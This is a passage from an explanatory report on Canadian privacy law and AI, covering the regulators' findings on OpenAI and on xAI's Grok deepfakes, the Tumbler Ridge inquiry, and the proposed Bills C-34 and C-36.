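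Quebec's Commission took a third position and did not rule out consent for scraped data. It accepted that a website's terms might tell users clearly enough that others could collect their posts, including for AI training, but OpenAI had not documented whether the sites it used did this. The Commission said OpenAI should not collect data when in doubt. OpenAI must also check that it is not collecting information about children under 14 without a parent's or guardian's consent.

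OpenAI argued that these rules did not apply because of Quebec's exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material. The Commission accepted that some licensed news articles might qualify, but not everything on the web. It also rejected the claim that ChatGPT's answers are journalism. The model answers individuals' questions by statistical prediction, without the editorial judgment or rigour about accuracy that the courts look for.

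The Commission also objected to ChatGPT's default training setting and OpenAI's retention of old datasets. Since 22 September 2023, Quebec has required technological products with privacy settings to default to the most protective one. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which allows training on users' chats, was on by default. OpenAI argued that the rule covered only the disclosure of information to others, but the Commission read it as covering collection and use too. The Commission left the retention issue unresolved because OpenAI keeps old datasets as a scientific record without specifically telling users. It recommended that OpenAI either tell them or destroy or anonymize the information, and it reserved the option of issuing orders.

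The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, concluded that "harmonization takes a hit". Joint investigations had helped the four regulators develop a common interpretation of their laws. A developer that follows the OPC's interpretation may still be breaking the law in British Columbia and Alberta.

### What the Clearview rulings add

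OpenAI relied partly on the Alberta court's 2025 judgment in the Clearview case. The court had said that someone who posts on a website without using privacy settings expects search engines to index the material. OpenAI argued that language models also use public web data in socially useful ways. The regulators answered that people had known about search engines for years, whereas ChatGPT was new and could generate false statements instead of pointing to a source. They agreed that adults may have lower expectations of privacy for what they choose to post, but did not accept that those expectations disappear.

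The judgment also widened Alberta's exemption for published information, but this probably helps OpenAI only to a limited extent. The regulators noted that, under Alberta's regulation, the exemption still applies only if it is reasonable to assume that the person concerned provided the information. Indiscriminate scraping collects a great deal of information about people that others wrote. A developer who collected only what people had published about themselves would have a better case, but it is hard to see how anyone could separate that information from the rest of the web.

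Clearview lost in Alberta because its purpose was unreasonable, while the regulators accepted ChatGPT's purpose and objected to the scale and manner of the collection. That difference could matter in court. OpenAI said it knew of no Canadian case in which regulators had condemned the use of publicly accessible information for an acceptable purpose. The regulators cited the OPC's earlier decision on RateMDs, a website for reviewing doctors, for the principle that a practice can be inappropriate even when its overall purpose is appropriate. The Alberta judgment does not settle whether a court would agree with them about a language model.

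OpenAI also argued that British Columbia's privacy law could not apply to conduct that PIPEDA already covered. The regulators replied that a federal order exempts activity within the province from PIPEDA's privacy rules, and that the province's Court of Appeal had recently confirmed the commissioner's jurisdiction in another joint investigation of a cross-border company, apparently Clearview. This makes it difficult for a foreign developer to avoid the province's stricter consent rule by invoking the federal one, but it does not settle how the provincial rule applies to training data.

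### Remedies and deadlines

The most important remedy is the filter, which masks names, telephone numbers and other identifying details before training. OpenAI said it had used the filter throughout the training of its current models. It reported that the filter found 98 to 99% of the personal information in a public benchmark and wrongly flagged 3 to 6% of the text instances. These figures are good, but OpenAI obtained them after fine-tuning the filter on a small part of the same benchmark, so it may do worse on the open web. Even at the benchmark rate, the filter would miss 10,000 to 20,000 of every million pieces of personal information. It masks the identifiers attached to an opinion or a diagnosis but may leave the rest of the text in place.

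The regulators had originally recommended more. They wanted OpenAI to stop collecting from sources with significant personal information, such as social media and forums, and to remove the influence of unlawfully collected data from its models or show why it could not. OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects. It nevertheless agreed to several further measures:

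- on publication of the joint report, a Canadian blog post about its privacy practices;
- by 6 August 2026, a fuller explanation of its training sources, and a notice about training that people without an account would see before their first prompt;
- by 6 November 2026, more readable data exports with instructions for challenging them, and a report on how it protects retired datasets;
- also by 6 November, a test of a safeguard that would make ChatGPT refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives.

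OpenAI must report to the regulators every quarter until it has met all these commitments. Both deadlines have passed, but there is no public confirmation that it met them. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Newsroom* lists no announcement on the subject up to 25 November 2026. This is not evidence that OpenAI missed the deadlines, since it promised to report only to the regulators.

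### The Tumbler Ridge inquiry

British Columbia's commissioner is pursuing OpenAI over a separate matter. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the B.C. town of Tumbler Ridge and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over worrying behaviour but had not told the police.

After the press reported the connection, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and how its applications had interacted with the shooter. According to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026), OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. On 27 October the office announced that OpenAI was challenging the order. The company has applied to the Supreme Court of British Columbia for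 judicial review, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The inquiry covers how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, including details from users' conversations. It also covers whether a reasonable person would consider that use appropriate, given that the answers might influence behaviour. This applies the appropriate purposes test to much more than training data. In the joint investigation, the regulators had accepted ChatGPT's general purpose and did not assess its many particular uses.

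The inquiry appears to be British Columbia's alone, as La Presse Canadienne mentions no role for the OPC or any other regulator.

Some of the evidence may also become public through court proceedings in California. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI there, and that a judge has ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The commissioner's order also covers OpenAI's internal policies and practices, which the conversations would not reveal.

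## What happened to AIDA, and who can enforce these duties now?

The four regulators judged OpenAI under general privacy statutes because Canada had no broad law on AI. The federal government had proposed one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022. According to The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27. The other two parts would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules and created a tribunal for privacy cases.

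### AIDA and the voluntary code

AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, and publish a plain description of each system. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, it would also have allowed ministerial orders and created AI-specific offences. For the most serious offences, a company could have been fined $25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

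The original bill predated ChatGPT by five months and left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent amendments to the parliamentary committee studying the bill. The amendments listed seven areas of high-impact use, including employment, health care and policing. They also added separate duties for developers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, who would have had to assess and test their systems before release.

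While the bill was in committee, the government relied on a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which it had launched in September 2023. Companies that signed it promised, among other things, to test their systems against attack and to describe the types of training data they had used. ITBusiness.ca's *Canadian privacy czars release principles for responsible development of AI* reported that eight more companies, including IBM, had signed by 7 December, the day the commissioners issued the Principles.

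The Principles had a firmer legal basis than the code or the bill because they interpreted statutes that already applied. A company could ignore the code without penalty, and AIDA could not bind anyone until Parliament passed it. In December 2023, ITBusiness.ca wrote that the bill was unlikely to take effect for several years. But privacy law covers only personal information, whereas AIDA's duties depended on what a system might do to people, whatever data it used.

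The OPC wanted Parliament to pass a stronger version of C-27. Tech Newsday's *Proposed overhaul of Canada’s private sector privacy law* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Dufresne called the bill "a step in the right direction" and asked Parliament to recognize privacy as a fundamental right. His office also asked Parliament to add handling personal information for inappropriate purposes to the bill's list of violations subject to penalties. C-27 would have let the commissioner order companies to comply, but only the new tribunal could have imposed a penalty.

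C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued before the committee had finished its study (Gowling WLG, 2026). The duties in the Principles were unaffected because none of them depended on AIDA. However, the OPC was left without the power to issue orders, which would have been useful to it seventeen months later.

### The Grok investigation

Grok is a chatbot made by the American company xAI and built into the social network X, which X Corp. operates. In late December 2025, xAI made it easier to edit pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. Within days, users were generating sexualized deepfakes of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children.

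Dufresne opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January 2026 and published his findings on 11 June in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). He found that both companies had broken PIPEDA's rules on consent and appropriate purposes. He took no position on the number of images. X Corp. had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI had no reliable way to count the images made in its separate app.

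The OPC held that a fake image is personal information because it appears to be about an identifiable person, even if nothing in it happened. The companies therefore needed consent, which had to be express because the images were sensitive, people who post holiday photographs do not expect this use, and the risks included blackmail and job loss. Neither company had a process for asking the people depicted.

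The companies argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". xAI said that the person who typed the prompt had collected and used the information. Both companies also said that users were acting for personal or artistic purposes, so PIPEDA did not require the companies to obtain consent. The OPC replied that the companies collected the prompts and pictures themselves, as their own privacy policies stated, and turned them into deepfakes with a commercial tool they had built and hosted. The OPC's reply is persuasive. If the companies were right, nobody would be answerable under PIPEDA for the images, because the Act does not cover individuals acting for purely personal purposes.

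The finding on purposes goes further than the Principles. In 2023 the commissioners listed intimate images made without consent under an emerging no-go zone for content created "for malicious purposes". X Corp. and xAI said they had never intended Grok to make such images, and the OPC accepted that they had a genuine business interest in an image generator. But it decided that this interest did not extend to a generator that allowed nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes. It judged the companies partly by what their tool could do, so a developer with an innocent aim can still fail the test if its safeguards are weak.

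The OPC also accepted that verifying the consent of everyone depicted might be impractical on a public social network, but it did not excuse the companies, since they had chosen to release the tool there. It considered that they could have built in strong safeguards before launch at comparable cost. It did not say how often a safeguard may fail before the purpose becomes inappropriate, which developers will want to know because a sufficiently determined user can probably get a prohibited picture out of most image models.

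The companies' privacy impact assessments (PIAs) were late or incomplete. X Corp. had assessed the image model that Grok adopted in December 2024. It did not update the assessment to cover the replacement, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, eight months after its release and well after the scandal. xAI assessed Grok in general but not the Grok account on X, which posts its pictures publicly in reply to users. xAI argued that the account involved no new data processing. The OPC answered that publishing an image to everyone in a conversation affects privacy differently from showing it to one user. xAI had also rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk. PIPEDA does not require PIAs, so these failings were not separate violations, but the OPC used them as evidence that the companies had not properly considered the risks.

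X Corp. and xAI learned of the problem on 28 December. They took until 8 January to stop the Grok account from answering such requests, and until 14 January to apply the same block to their other Grok services. X Corp. later reported that the measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations". The OPC found this hard to assess because X Corp. had not disclosed the total.

The OPC recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying their new measures made a suspension unwarranted. They agreed to the other recommendations, including annual independent audits and regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and promised quarterly progress reports. The OPC classed the complaint as well-founded but unresolved, a worse result than the "conditionally resolved" it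 had given OpenAI a month earlier.

Privacy Commissioner Dufresne could not make the companies behind Grok suspend the tool. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) repeats his request for the power to issue orders and impose penalties. He could still apply to the Federal Court, but the tool could stay online in the meantime.

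### What Bill C-36 would change

Four days after the Grok findings, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, tabled Bill C-36. The law firm Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes the bill as the third attempt in six years to reform the federal privacy law for business. The bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which would still rely mainly on consent but would recognize privacy as a fundamental right. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that the bill does not revive AIDA. In its 2026 AI strategy, the government prefers targeted laws to a single AI act, according to The Legal 500.

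The bill would turn several of the commissioners' 2023 recommendations into legal duties for businesses under federal law. It would require privacy impact assessments (PIAs) and make it an offence to re-identify people from de-identified information, with exceptions for purposes such as security testing. The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reports that businesses would also have to treat children's data as sensitive, which would make part of the commissioners' vague call for greater safeguards for children a specific legal duty.

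The bill would also require an organization to explain its use of an automated system for a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and to describe its use of such systems in its privacy policy. WeirFoulds notes that these rules cover more than decisions, so a bank that scores job applicants probably could not avoid them by leaving the final choice to a manager.

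C-36 has two levels of financial sanction. Torys' *Bill C-36* (2026) gives the maximum administrative penalty as $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and the maximum fine for an offence as $25 million or 5%, whichever is greater in each case. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) says that offences would involve criminal charges, prosecution and sentencing, so the new regulator could not impose the higher amount itself, although The Next Web reports that it could. Offences include knowingly breaching certain duties and disobeying an order that the regulator has confirmed on review. An ordinary violation would expose a company only to the lower level. People harmed by a violation could also sue.

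A new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner would investigate complaints and could issue a notice of contravention containing orders and penalties. The wider commission this official belongs to could review the notice, and a company could appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court. If this system had existed in June 2026, the regulator could have ordered X Corp. and xAI to suspend Grok Imagine instead of only recommending that they do so, though the companies could have contested the order.

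### Chatbots under Bill C-34

C-36 builds on C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government had tabled on 10 June. C-34 is best known for its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but it also covers major AI chatbots. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties.

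The blog MediaPolicy.ca (2026), in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, describes the central requirement as a digital safety plan that must satisfy the Commission. Law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to Cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist. He was writing mainly about the social media rules, but the criticism matters for chatbots too, because developers will know little about what a duty to act responsibly requires until someone defines it.

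### Who should enforce privacy law?

C-36 would enlarge this commission, rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, and give it the OPC's responsibility for private companies. The OPC would continue to oversee federal institutions under the Privacy Act. C-27 would have left investigations of companies with the OPC, so this transfer is the most contentious part of the new bill.

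The Government of Canada (2026) presented C-36 as a key part of its national AI strategy and a way to strengthen privacy law as AI spreads. Those aims explain the new powers better than the choice of who should hold them, and the Department of Justice's statement describes the new structure without giving reasons for it. There is a reasonable case for a single regulator. The Grok images were both a privacy violation and harmful content, and with two regulators X Corp. might face two investigations and conflicting instructions. A single regulator could also assess whether a safety measure, such as an age check, collects too much personal information. But these arguments don't explain why the OPC could not have the new powers and cooperate with a separate safety regulator.

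Critics object mainly to the new body's lack of independence. The Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament, whose appointment both houses must approve. The digital rights group OpenMedia complains in *Fix Bill C-36* that Cabinet would appoint the new commission, which would report to Solomon, the minister also trying to attract AI investment to Canada. It adds that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and safety regulators this way. Britain and Australia, at least, keep them separate. The conflict of interest is a serious concern even if no minister ever interferes, because the largest penalties would probably fall on the kind of company the minister wants to attract.

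OpenMedia's director, Matt Hatfield, made a similar argument about C-34 to the House of Commons heritage committee on 17 November. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the group asked for MPs from all parties to vet nominees to the commission, and for the commission to be unable to act without a full quorum. These changes would answer part of the objection while keeping the merger. David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, opposes the transfer itself. Geist interviewed him in Law Bytes' *Episode 275*, whose title describes the transfer as "unnecessarily risky policy".

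In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne welcomed the fundamental right to privacy, the recognition of children's best interests, mandatory privacy impact assessments and stronger enforcement. He did not take a side on the transfer when the bill came out, but promised to give Parliament his views later. His restraint is striking because he had long sought the power to issue orders, which the bill would give to someone else.

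### When the new rules could begin

The House of Commons began second-reading debate on Bill C-34 on 21 October 2026, and the heritage committee opened hearings in November. MediaPolicy.ca reported that by 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

C-36 has moved more slowly. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) listed it at second reading and recorded no activity since its introduction on 15 June. On 26 October, Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, still included privacy reform among the digital bills before Parliament.

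Even if C-36 passes soon, businesses may have years to prepare. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the expected start at about 2030, apparently based on Geist's estimate. Until the new Act takes effect, the OPC remains the federal regulator for private companies, with the powers it had when X Corp. and xAI refused to suspend Grok Imagine. Regulators in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta can still issue binding orders under their own laws.
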